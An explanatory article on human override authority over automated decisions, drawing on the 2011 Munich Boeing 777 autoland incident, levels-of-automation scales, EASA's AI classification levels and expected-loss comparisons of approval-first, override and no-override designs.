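# Overridable Automatic Decisions: Human Authority and Safety When People and AI Systems Share Control

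## What it means for a person to keep authority over an automatic decision

Some machines choose an action and carry it out without waiting for approval, while a person keeps the power to stop or change what they do. Autopilots, driver-assistance systems, some missile defences and the software agents that edit a programmer's files all work this way. Such a choice is an *automatic decision*. The *end user* is the person who works with the system while it runs, such as a pilot, driver, clinician or programmer. An *override* is the end user's act of stopping, reversing or replacing something the system has decided or done. Much of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from aviation, where pilots have shared control with automation for decades.

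### An automatic landing at Munich

On 3 November 2011, a Boeing 777 arrived at Munich from Manchester with 162 people aboard. The captain had chosen an automatic landing, in which the autopilot follows a radio beam along the runway's centreline, sets the aircraft down and then steers it along the ground. The pilots could press a button on the thrust levers to order a go-around, which would make the aircraft abandon the landing and climb away for another attempt.

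According to the 2018 report on the flight by Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, another airliner taking off just ahead had passed in front of the beam's antenna and distorted the signal. All three receivers on the Boeing picked up the same distorted signal, so no fault warning appeared, and the autopilot followed the beam to the left. The aircraft began to bank about 50 feet above the runway. The crew noticed at about 30 feet, and the captain pressed the go-around button just as the left main wheels touched the ground.

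The automatic go-around did not engage because Boeing's design switches it off once the computed height of the landing gear is below 2 feet and a sensor registers weight on either side. The autopilot stayed on, and about seven seconds after touchdown the aircraft ran off the left edge of the runway at 123 knots. The pilots' pressure on the rudder pedals finally disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft swung right, crossed the runway and stopped in the grass on the far side, and nobody was hurt.

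### Which part of the work carries the authority

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, identified four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and action, and carrying the action out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions in the same system. At Munich, all four were automatic. Receivers picked up the beam, computers calculated the aircraft's position relative to it, the autopilot chose a correction to the left, and the control surfaces moved. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) names the same functions in its guidance on machine learning.

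*Authority* is the ability to make decisions without needing approval from the other team member. This ties it to the third function, selecting a decision. A machine that only gathers and analyses data, or only carries out orders, does not make the decision. A machine has authority when its own decision takes effect without approval, even if a person can reverse it. A person and a machine can therefore both have authority over the same matter, and the design must settle whose decision prevails when they differ.

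The traffic alert and collision avoidance system on airliners performs the third function, selecting an action, but leaves authority with the pilot. When it predicts a mid-air collision, it announces a manoeuvre, such as "climb, climb, climb", but it has no link to the flight controls. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, explains that pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds but may disregard the advice when they are sure it is wrong.

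A committee of the US National Research Council drew the same line when it considered new air traffic control systems. According to Sheridan, whom Inagaki quotes, the members concluded after long debate that machines could and should do most of the acquiring and analysing of information. Apart from certain decision aids, they left decisions to human controllers. Pilots carry out those decisions, with autopilots doing much of the work.

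The boundary is not strict, because whoever filters the information also shapes the choice. Inagaki's example is an engine fire during takeoff. Past a certain speed, the pilot should normally continue the takeoff even if an engine fails, and designers delay the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to, for example, 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds have passed. There are good reasons to spare the pilot the distraction, but the designers have still decided in advance what the pilot will hear while making the decision. Judging who holds authority therefore requires looking at the earlier functions too.

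### Ten levels, and the step from five to six

The best-known way to describe how a person and a computer divide a decision comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Their scale has ten levels, which later writers usually give in a condensed form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
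| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation once the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it selects to do so |
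| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The levels that matter most for an overridable decision are 5, 6 and 7, which differ in what happens when the person does nothing. At level 5 the system waits indefinitely. At level 6 it acts once the time for a veto runs out. At level 7 it has already begun to act by the time the person hears of it, so an override can only interrupt or undo the action. That may be enough for an unwanted turn, since a pilot can level the wings again, but not for a shell that has already been fired.

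Aegis, a combat system for warships, has a mode in which the weapon-delivery process runs automatically but an operator must press the fire button, which corresponds to level 5. It also has a fully automated mode, in which the ship defends itself without the operator. Inagaki explains that this mode exists because there may be too little time for an operator to complete the necessary actions.

Inagaki places the automatic ground collision avoidance system of combat aircraft at level 6. When the computer predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it sounds a "pull-up" warning. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does not intervene. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the recovery. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the National Academies' review of research on people working with AI systems, reports that this system has saved lives but may make pilots complacent.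 The veto is unusual because the pilot prevents the automatic recovery by performing the same maneuver first. An unconscious pilot cannot use this veto but needs the automatic recovery.

Moving the automation one level up or down also changes the operator's work. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant, with the automation set at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the task sequence, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. The operators were computer models, so the results describe time and workload under the model's assumptions, not how often a real operator would catch a mistake.

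Inagaki holds that the person remains the final authority up to level 5 and no longer does from level 6. This is a defensible place for the line, because from there on the machine can act with no human decision at all. But it puts an operator with ten minutes to veto in the same class as one with half a second, and those two people have very different control over what happens. The level number shows who must act to change the outcome. Whether that person can do so is a separate matter. (Some researchers reject level scales altogether, as the National Academies note, partly because the scales seem to treat people and machines as interchangeable.)

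### Consent and exception

Pilots and aircraft designers use other names for the same distinction. In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) classified cockpit automation by how the pilot manages it. Under *management by consent*, the automation pursues goals the pilot has set, but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Under *management by exception*, the automation can perform everything the mission requires, and does so unless the pilot objects.

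Under consent, or *approval first*, the system acts only after a person agrees, which matches level 5. Under exception, or *automatic unless overridden*, the system acts unless a person stops it. This covers level 6, and also level 7 if the person can still interrupt or reverse the action. The middle band of EASA's levels for AI, which includes automatic decisions under human oversight, also includes automatic unless overridden.

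Billings's example of consent is the Airbus A320. Its computers can store a complete programmed descent, but the aircraft will not leave its cruising altitude until a pilot acts to enable the descent. Billings knew of no earlier example in aircraft automation. Approval and override can coexist in one machine, since the same aircraft holds its course for hours without needing approval. A designer therefore has to choose between them for each decision, rather than once for a whole aircraft, car or software agent.

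Billings liked consent because it keeps pilots involved and informed about what the system is about to do, and gives them a chance to object. But Billings worried that pilots could come to give consent out of habit, and thought it would take more research to learn how to prevent that. Billings also noted that older airliners have a yaw damper, a device that continuously steadies the nose, and that because pilots can switch it off, one could argue that it too runs by consent. By that definition, almost every machine with an off switch would run by consent. The distinction is only useful if consent means agreeing to an action *before* it happens. At Munich, for example, the captain had agreed to an automatic landing, but nobody had agreed to a swerve towards the grass, and from the first wobble of the beam the pilots were managing by exception.

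### The right, the means and the time

When people say that a human "can always override" a system, they may mean that the person has the right to intervene, under the rules or because of their job. They may also mean that the system has a working override control, or that the person can notice the problem, understand it and use that control in time. The override protects people only when all three are true.

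The Munich crew had the right to override the autopilot. Their airline's manuals required pilots to guard the controls throughout automatic approaches and to be ready to disconnect the autopilot and land or go around by hand.

A pilot may be fully responsible for a flight and still lack the means to override a particular automatic action. Billings explains that the A320's flight computers prevent the pilot from exceeding set limits on bank and pitch, unless the pilot switches off parts of the computers or flies below their cutoff values. In the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, the pilot can override the automatic protection by applying extra force to the controls. Billings thought that hard limits put designers, rather than pilots, in ultimate command.

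People can also lose a means of override partway through an operation, as the Munich crew did when the go-around button stopped working. FlightGlobal reported that the same logic affected an Emirates crew at Dubai in August 2016, whose go-around switches no longer worked because their 777 had already touched the runway. The Munich crew could still have disconnected the autopilot with a switch on either control column. Boeing's procedures also allowed pilots to go around after touchdown by pushing the thrust levers forward by hand, but once they selected reverse thrust, they had to stop. The crew judged a manual go-around from the ground more dangerous than staying down. The BFU concluded that the captain did not use the disconnect switch in time because he had prepared for an automatic go-around. Neither pilot had noticed that the automatic go-around was no longer available.

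A person also needs time to override a decision. The *intervention window* runs from the moment a person could first notice a wrong decision to the last moment at which an override still helps. At Munich, the aircraft touched down about 420 metres past the start of the runway, a distance it covered in roughly six seconds at its landing speed. It began banking left during those six seconds, and the window for the go-around button closed at touchdown. The window for the disconnect switch stayed open longer, perhaps until the aircraft left the runway some seven seconds later. A wrong decision can therefore have a different window for each control, and a person under pressure has to know which are still open.

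When an engine fails during the takeoff run, Inagaki writes, pilots have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to abort and begin to close the throttles. That assumes they are already paying close attention, but people who supervise a reliable machine often aren't, and clearer displays help only if they are looking. The National Academies trace the problem to poor vigilance, misplaced trust, weak feedback from the system and lower engagement from having less to do. The better the automation performs, the less likely its supervisor is to know what is going on when it fails.

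An end user can err by letting a wrong automatic decision stand (a *missed override*) or by stopping or changing a right one (a *needless override*). The captain at Munich did not let the decision stand, but a late attempt can leave the aircraft on much the same path as no attempt. Investigators need to tell the two apart because they call for different fixes. A pilot who never noticed the wrong decision may need a better warning, while one who pressed a button that no longer worked needs a working control or a clear sign that it has failed.

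The same airline's training manual shows how easily pilots could make the opposite error of intervening when they don't need to. When a monitor on the 777 detects significant interference with the landing beam, the autopilot ignores the bad signal and uses the aircraft's own motion sensors to hold it steady. Most interference is brief, and the manual requires no immediate action unless the autopilot behaves erratically. A pilot who took control every time the beam was disturbed would often interrupt an autopilot that was already handling the problem. At Munich, the first visible sign that the autopilot was not handling it was a slight bank to the left, a few seconds before touchdown.

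## How to classify a system by the authority its user keeps

Before a system enters service, regulators have to judge how much control people will keep over it. The most detailed scheme comes from EASA, whose March 2024 guidance sorts AI systems into three levels, each divided in two, by the authority the end user keeps. It covers only systems that contain machine learning, which is software that derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A conventional autopilot like the one at Munich therefore has no level under this scheme, however many decisions it makes.

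### Six levels and four kinds of oversight

The levels build on the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues described. At level 1, the system helps a person gather information, analyse it or choose, but the person decides. At level 2, the system can select an action and carry it out, but the person can override it at any time. At level 3, the system decides and acts while a person watches from a distance or nobody watches.

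| Level | Name | What the system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Supports gathering and analysing information | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Supports the user's decision | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Directed decisions, automatic actions | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decisions and actions | Partial |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decisions and actions | Limited, upon alerting |
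| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decisions and actions | Not applicable |

EASA defines the four terms in the third column by what the end user is able to do:

- *Directed*: the user can actively monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. This is full authority.
- *Supervised*: the user can still monitor the tasks and intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions and carries out some actions in relative independence. User and system must keep a shared awareness of the situation. This is partial authority.
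- *Safeguarded*: the user oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it. This is limited authority. Depending on events and on the operating plan, the user may go back to partial or full authority.
- *Non-supervised*: no end user takes part in the operation, so nobody can override the system.

Directing a system differs only slightly from supervising it. In both cases the user can intervene in every action, but only a user who directs the system can also cross-check every decision. Suppose a system picks a new cruising altitude and begins to climb. If the pilot could check the altitude against the weather and fuel figures and reject it before the climb, the pilot directed the decision. If the pilot was busy and learned of the new altitude from the climb itself, the pilot can still level off but has only supervised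 the decision.

### How to assign a level

The applicant, usually the company seeking approval for a system, first lists every end user who will interact with the system, with their roles, responsibilities and expected training. For each user, it then lists their goals and the *high-level tasks* they will perform with the system. EASA wants these tasks described at the highest level at which person and system interact, such as landing the aircraft, not as separate steps inside the software.

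Next, the applicant defines the system's boundaries and describes how people will operate it and who does what, including when it works badly. The applicant then breaks the system's functions down far enough to show which ones use machine learning. The applicant chooses a level and justifies the choice only after these steps, leaving out tasks that the person does alone and tasks that belong to equipment without machine learning.

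EASA also warns applicants not to divide the system into very small functions. For example, a camera-based landing aid that shows the pilot the runway's location is level 1A, because the system as a whole only adds to what the pilot sees. Its software might automatically discard blurred images thousands of times in a flight, unsupervised. That function would look like level 3B if classified alone, even though nobody expects the pilot to supervise it.

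The applicant then classifies the system at the highest level it reaches in any shared task. If the same landing aid could also order and fly a go-around, which the pilot could cancel, the whole system would move up to 2A, even if crews used only the display on 99 of every 100 flights. An applicant in doubt between two levels should assume the higher one.

The classification depends heavily on how the applicant describes the high-level task, because taking the highest level makes it stricter and the warning against slicing makes it more lenient. A broad description can hide an important function. If a machine-learning system decided when to hold back the engine-fire bell during takeoff, an applicant could describe it as organising information for the pilot, which is level 1A. The pilot would then have "full" authority over the takeoff without knowing about the fire. A reviewer can guard against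 this by asking, for each hidden function, whether a wrong output would change what the user knows when deciding.

### Why the level stays fixed while modes change

An autopilot may hold an altitude, then follow a landing beam, then hand the aircraft back to the pilot within half an hour. On most scales of automation, its level would change each time, but its EASA level would stay the same because it describes the highest capability the system offers, not what the system is doing at the moment. The level also helps determine which of the agency's requirements the developer has to meet. The developer needs to know these requirements before building the system, and cannot apply stricter development methods only to the minutes when the system has more power.

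A fixed level also depends on the system gaining no new abilities in service. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposed European rules, that it does not let certified systems keep learning during operations. Developers have to train them offline and introduce updates through a controlled process. Without that limit, a system could gain abilities that no longer fit the level it had when the agency approved it.

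However, a fixed level does not show which override works at a given moment. If the Munich autopilot had used machine learning and been classified as level 2A, it would have kept that level after the go-around button stopped working. Pilots and investigators therefore need a separate record of which controls work in which mode. EASA already expects applicants to describe scenarios in which the system performs badly, and those descriptions could include this record.

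### Three cases at the boundaries

When an aircraft passes from one air traffic controller to the next, the pilots change to a new radio frequency. Suppose an AI system proposes the frequency, and the pilots either accept it or enter another. EASA classifies this as level 1B because the system supports a choice between alternatives, even if there are only two. A system that only sorted incoming information would be level 1A.

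The cockpit aid FOR-DEC AI, made by Kairós Aeroespacial, also seems to belong at 1B. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as helping crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, while leaving the decision to the pilot.

The frequency suggestion is harder to classify if the radio tunes itself once the pilot presses "accept". EASA writes that at 1B the user alone carries out the selected action, but adds in a note that a level 1 system may act automatically without changing its level. Yet EASA's 2A also includes any system that automatically carries out a course of action the user has chosen, such as setting up the aircraft for its approach. The self-tuning radio would be 2A under the rule for doubtful cases.

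EASA's main example of 2A is an automatic landing. At a set height on the approach, called the decision height, the aircraft must either land or go around. The system makes that choice and acts on it. The system still counts as 2A because the pilot can monitor it fully and can go around even after it has decided to land.

The radio waits for the pilot's approval, while the automatic landing continues unless the pilot objects. Level 2A therefore includes both systems that need approval before they act and systems that act unless overridden, so a designer who knows that a system is 2A still has to choose between the two.

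The example for 2B is a virtual co-pilot on an aircraft with a reduced crew. The pilot and the system share tasks and goals, talk in ordinary language and adjust their plans as they go. EASA gives three features that place such a system above 2A: it takes over some authority for decisions, it shares an awareness of the situation with the pilot, and it can change the division of tasks in real time. EASA does not say whether one of these would be enough. For example, a system might trade tasks with the pilot throughout a flight and still submit every decision to a cross-check. The rule for doubtful cases would make it 2B, with partial authority for the pilot, but under EASA's definition of "directed" the pilot would have full authority.

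The levels differ in whether the user can check every decision or only stop every action, and in whether the user can step in at any time or only when an alert shows that safety requires it. A pilot can override both the automatic landing and the virtual co-pilot, so the existence of an override does not distinguish full authority from partial authority. Nor does it distinguish level 2 from level 3, because at 3A an operator who supervises a fleet of drones can still end one drone's flight after an alert.

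Under the 2024 guidance, a system whose user can override it at any time belongs at level 2. Someone who knew only an older description of the levels might place any overridable system at 3A. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, gave that description in a summary of EASA's 2023 AI roadmap for Halldale. The summary uses "overridden" only at level 3, where people can override the system's decisions at 3A but not at 3B.

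### Can authority be full when the system decides?

A system that decides to land without anyone's approval has authority of its own. Yet EASA's guidance gives the pilot of such a system full authority, and elsewhere describes level 2 as a partial release of authority to the system.

These statements are consistent if full authority need not mean sole authority. The pilot can check, reverse or replace any of the system's decisions at any time, and the system cannot prevent this. Similarly, a manager who can cancel any order the staff place still controls the budget.

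But the manager has to see the orders before the goods arrive. EASA's definition of "directed" requires that the user be able to cross-check every decision, but sets no minimum time for doing so. The boundary test for level 2 is even looser, because it requires that the user be able to intervene in every decision "and/or" action. Under a literal reading, a system would pass even if its user could stop every action but never examine the decisions behind them.

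Inagaki draws the line between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, which would put an automatic landing decision outside the pilot's final authority. This test is easy to apply because it depends only on whether the machine can act without approval. EASA's test is closer to what people usually mean by control, but an applicant could formally pass it with an override that nobody has time to use.

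It is therefore safer to treat "full authority" as a claim that the applicant has to prove. For each automatic decision, the applicant should show what the user can see, how long the user has to act, and whether the information comes from a source other than the system. This independence matters because a cross-check against the same faulty data will not reveal the error. At Munich, for example, a pilot who compared the three receivers would have found them in agreement.

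### Objections to level scales

Some researchers think levels are the wrong tool altogether. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and colleagues (2013) rejected the idea that autonomy can be measured on a single scale. A machine may be able to do a task without help but have no freedom to choose what to do, or the reverse, and a single level hides the difference. They also disputed the assumption that a machine can take over a person's function without changing the rest of the work. The person usually gains new work, such as watching the machine and figuring out what it is doing.

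Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that more automation need not mean less human control, and so put the two on separate axes. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer still chooses the picture and the moment. The lower levels of EASA's scheme fit this view, since automation increases from 1A to 2A while the user keeps full authority. From 2B upwards, each increase in automation reduces the user's authority.

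Onnasch, Wickens, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments and found that with more automation, people did better in routine work and had less to do, but coped worse when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, questioned this evidence for level scales. They looked for the same trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. If the trade-off does not carry over to complex work, a designer cannot use a system's level to predict how well people will handle its failures.

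*Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (Endsley, 2018) defends the scales, arguing that the level of automation remains a central design choice. Designers do have to decide how much of each function to automate, and they need some way to describe the options. In the pooled experiments, the harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, which is roughly the step from EASA's level 1A to 1B. Problems with oversight can therefore begin before level 2, since a user can accept a bad recommendation as carelessly as a bad automatic action.

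EASA wants its levels to serve as a common reference for all branches of aviation, so that it can decide which requirements apply to which system. This purpose is more modest than the one these critics attack, and it does not require a level to predict how often people will make mistakes. The criticism matters more when a manufacturer or an airline presents "level 2A, full authority" as if it were evidence of safety.

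The level also does not measure how much damage an error could do, which EASA rates separately. The agency will not initially accept machine learning in aircraft components that need either of the two strictest grades of development assurance, however much authority the pilot keeps.

### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions in Europe, objects to giving AI any authority over a flight. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could appear to grant AI "operational authority, even limited" where safety is at stake. ECA's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* (August 2025) bases the pilot's position on international rules that make the pilot in command the final authority over the flight, and on European rules that allow pilots to depart from procedures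 in an emergency.

In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, set out what they would accept. An AI system should offer the pilot options, never a single fixed outcome, and should show how it selected them and how confident it is in each. The pilot chooses one option or none, and starts any action. The pilot must also be able to override any automation that acts on the AI system's output.

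Most systems at levels 1A and 1B could meet these conditions, though a radio aid that proposed only one frequency might not. Some 2A systems could too, if the pilot chooses an approach configuration from several options and then starts the system that sets it up. The automatic landing decision and the virtual co-pilot would not meet the conditions, even though the pilot can override both. The pilots' groups consider an override necessary but not sufficient, because they do not want the system to make the choice.

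One of their reasons is that liability may be unclear when a pilot and an AI system share a decision. Pilots might then protect themselves instead of looking for the best outcome. Another is that an AI system may stop responding when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or may invent a solution without warning the crew. A pilot can draw on experience in situations that no designer foresaw.

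The two groups weaken their case when they ask that AI have no more authority than "any normal aircraft system". Some normal aircraft systems already have a good deal of authority. The A320's computers, for example, limit the aircraft's bank and pitch. By that standard, AI could have some operational authority too.

Their argument about transparency is stronger. Engineers can trace a conventional limit back to a written rule, but they often cannot trace a trained model's decision in the same way. That is a good reason to keep such models out of critical functions until there is better evidence about them, but not to reject every automatic decision. EASA's restriction on the strictest grades partly keeps them out.

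### Where the rules stand

EASA's levels were not yet binding law in September 2026, but they already affect manufacturers. EASA says in its roadmap that it has been applying its first two AI concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the ordinary rules do not cover.

EASA opened the formal process on 10 November 2025 with a draft, NPA 2025-07, according to its conference paper (EASA, 2026). The draft responds to the EU's AI Act with general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and on 10 September Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The terms of reference for this work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*,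 base it on the 2024 guidance, so that guidance's definitions of "directed" and "supervised" still matter to anyone preparing an application.

EASA released a draft successor to the guidance, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft extends the guidance to level 3 and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The agency's current scheme also has a level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

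The changes to level 2 seem to be small. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that the user must still be able to override the system at any moment at both 2A and 2B. In 2024, EASA used "human-AI teaming" for all of level 2, but according to the post it now uses the term only for 2B. The draft also describes level 2 as a "progressive release of partial authority", which suggests a gradual handover from 2A to 2B but does not explain how a 2A user can have full authority after releasing some of it.

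mefby describes two new forms of oversight at Level 3. Under *remote oversight*, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under *delegated oversight*, an independent system built to imitate an attentive human supervisor takes over the monitoring.

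## How to choose between approval, override and no override

EASA's level 2 lets designers choose between requiring a person's approval before the system acts and having the system act automatically unless a person overrides it. Designers may also consider letting the system act with no override. The choice depends on how often the machine and the person each make mistakes, and on how serious those mistakes are.

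Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used this kind of comparison to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. They combined how likely each was to miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how bad each mistake would be, and how often failures occur. The same method works for overrides.

### What an override saves and what it costs

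The comparison needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that the automatic decision is wrong.
- d is the chance that the person catches a wrong decision in time.
- f is the chance that the person needlessly overrides a right decision.
- W is the loss from a wrong action.
- O is the loss from a needless override.

Without an override, every wrong decision takes effect, so the expected loss per decision is pW. With an override, a wrong decision takes effect only if the person misses it, but the person will also spoil some right decisions. If a caught error costs nothing, the expected loss is:

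p(1 − d)W + (1 − p)fO

The override is worth having when this total is smaller than pW, which simplifies to:

pdW > (1 − p)fO

The left side is the loss the person prevents, and the right side is the loss the person causes.

In an invented case, the system is wrong once in 100 decisions (p = 0.01). The person catches 60% of the wrong decisions (d = 0.6) and needlessly overrides 2% of the right ones (f = 0.02). A wrong action causes a loss of 100 units, and a needless override causes a loss of 10. The expected loss per decision is 1.0 without an override and about 0.60 with one, of which 0.40 comes from errors the person misses and about 0.20 from needless overrides.

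If engineers make the system ten times more reliable (p = 0.001) and nothing else changes, the expected loss falls to 0.10 without an override and about 0.24 with one. The override now adds more loss than it prevents, because the person still stops 2% of the right decisions and there are few wrong ones left to catch. With these figures, the expected losses are equal when the system is wrong about once in 300 decisions. If people watched the more reliable system less closely and caught only 30% of its errors, the losses would be equal at about one error in 150 decisions.

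A designer could also keep the override and reduce the harm from needless use. At p = 0.001, the override would again do more good than harm if the person needlessly stopped fewer than about 0.6% of right decisions, or if each needless override did less than about 3 units of harm. The designer might make needless overrides rare enough by showing more clearly what the system is doing, or make each one less harmful by letting the user pause an action rather than cancel it.

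A needless override can also do as much harm as a wrong action. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany although both had collision avoidance systems. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) recounts that one crew followed its system's advice to descend, while the other descended against its system's advice to climb. The two systems coordinate their advice, so a pilot who does the opposite may fly into the other aircraft's escape path. If O in the example were 100 instead of 10, the override would prevent a loss of 0.6 and cause one of about 2.0, even with the less reliable system.

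Catching an error may cause a loss too, such as the fuel and time for a second approach. If that loss is C, each catch saves only W − C. The captain at Munich noticed the autopilot's error, but so late that pressing the go-around button saved almost nothing.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured both sides of this comparison, with AI supervisors instead of people. Each supervisor watched recordings of other AI agents handling refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online retailer. It could replace one action, just before an irreversible step, without knowing whether the agent would fail. The researchers then restored the simulation to that point and let the agent continue. One supervisor, GPT-6 Luna, raised the success rate by 32.9 percentage points on the 62 runs that were heading for failure. It also intervened in 8 of the 25 runs that were heading for success. Those interventions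 did no measurable harm, but the researchers deducted 5 points for every interruption.

In that test, 71% of the runs were heading for failure. By the same figures, Luna's supervision would not be worthwhile if fewer than about 3% of runs were heading for failure. Designers who test an override on mostly faulty decisions can easily overestimate its value in normal use.

### When approval is worth the wait

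When a person has to approve each action, a wrong one cannot go ahead while they are looking elsewhere. They may still approve it, however, and right actions may come too late. Suppose that the person in the same example approves 30% of wrong proposals, and that a right action costs 20 units if it comes too late. The expected loss depends mostly on how many right actions the person approves in time:

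| Arrangement | Loss if p = 0.01 | Loss if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| No override | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Automatic unless overridden | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Approval first, 99.9% of right actions in time | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Approval first, 90% of right actions in time | 2.28 | 2.03 |

With the less reliable system, requiring approval before it acts is better than allowing an override as long as no more than about 1.5% of right actions come too late. If 10% come too late, requiring approval is the worst of the three arrangements, although it gives the person the most control.

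The table does not include the time a person spends on reviews. At p = 0.01, approval would lose its advantage over an override if the time for each review were worth 0.28 units. At p = 0.001, approval would be no better than having no override if that time were worth only 0.05 units.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) builds this cost into a formula for the share of an AI agent's actions that should go ahead without review. If the expected harm from one unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, a person should review every action. If the harm is lower, some actions can go ahead unreviewed, but not all, because errors spread through later unreviewed actions. In one example, the harm is 80% of the review cost and the best share of unreviewed actions is 8%. The paper presents the formula as a conceptual model, not an estimate from data, and the formula has no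 term for reviewers who approve a wrong action.

Reviewers make that mistake more often when they are overloaded. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less well when approval requests are too frequent or leave too little time. Asking for approval of trivial actions may therefore raise the error rate for serious ones above the 30% in the example.

Designers can also limit how much work stops while an agent waits for approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval and letting the agent continue with the rest. For example, an agent waiting for permission to pay an invoice can still sort the day's mail. Once the person decides, the agent should check the paused steps against current conditions before carrying them out.

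### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

Car designers face a similar choice about what a car should do when its driver fails to brake. It can warn the driver, who then decides what to do, or brake by itself. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares these options using a probability model in which the computer can also be wrong.

The computer in their model first judges whether the situation is unsafe, for instance because the car ahead is slowing sharply. If so, it checks whether the driver is braking, and it helps only if it detects no braking. When the danger is real and the driver has done nothing, a warning prevents an accident only if three things happen:

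1. The computer recognises the danger.
2. The computer recognises that the driver is not braking.
3. The driver responds to the warning in time.

Automatic braking needs only the first two, so it prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, however accurate the computer is. For example, if the three chances are 95%, 99% and 70%, a warning prevents about 66% of these accidents and automatic braking about 94%. The model assumes that the brakes always work and that the computer's two judgements fail independently.

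Both systems also intervene by mistake equally often, whenever the computer judges a safe situation to be unsafe. A false warning annoys drivers and may teach them to ignore later warnings, but false braking may cause the car behind to hit them. The computer could make fewer such mistakes by waiting for more information, but a warned driver would then have less time to react.

Inagaki and Sheridan did not assign a loss to each outcome, so their model alone cannot show that automatic braking is better overall. Whether it is better also depends on how rare dangerous situations are. Suppose a driver fails to respond to real danger once in 100,000 episodes of following another car, an accident is a loss of 100 units, and the loss from false braking is one unit greater than the loss from a false warning. With the chances above, automatic braking is better only if the computer mistakes fewer than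 about one in 3,500 safe episodes for dangerous ones.

The model's second case is a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The driver's car can give a warning or resist the lane change. Under *soft protection* the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it with more force. Under *hard protection* the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. Hard protection prevents the most accidents because a warning or soft protection works only if the driver gives up the lane change. But when the computer is wrong, hard protection blocks a safe lane change, while soft protection only makes it harder.

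Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested these designs in a driving simulator, with a computer that made no mistakes. Warnings did not prevent enough accidents because drivers sometimes disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though it was safer than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

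Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that it is not always right for a person to have final authority. When a driver fails to act, or has no time to, the machine may have to take authority without the driver's approval. This is mainly an argument against requiring approval first, and it gives less support to removing the override. They favour letting the driver take authority back from the machine, as soft protection does, and suggest the same remedy when the machine starts braking by mistake.

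That remedy may not work for emergency braking. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour of the Driver*, points out that a driver can easily take over from adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Pre-crash braking lasts only a few seconds, in which the driver would have to notice the mistake, judge it, decide to intervene and act. Even if an override exists, d is then close to zero.

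The calculation also changes if the automation makes drivers less careful. Japanese authorities feared this, and at the time of Inagaki's 2011 paper, pre-crash systems in Japan could reduce the damage from a collision but not prevent it. Inagaki doubted that many drivers would stop paying attention, since most would rarely see the system work and could do nothing useful with the few seconds it saved them. This argument is plausible for braking but less so for cruise control, which drivers use for hours and which gives them time to do something else.

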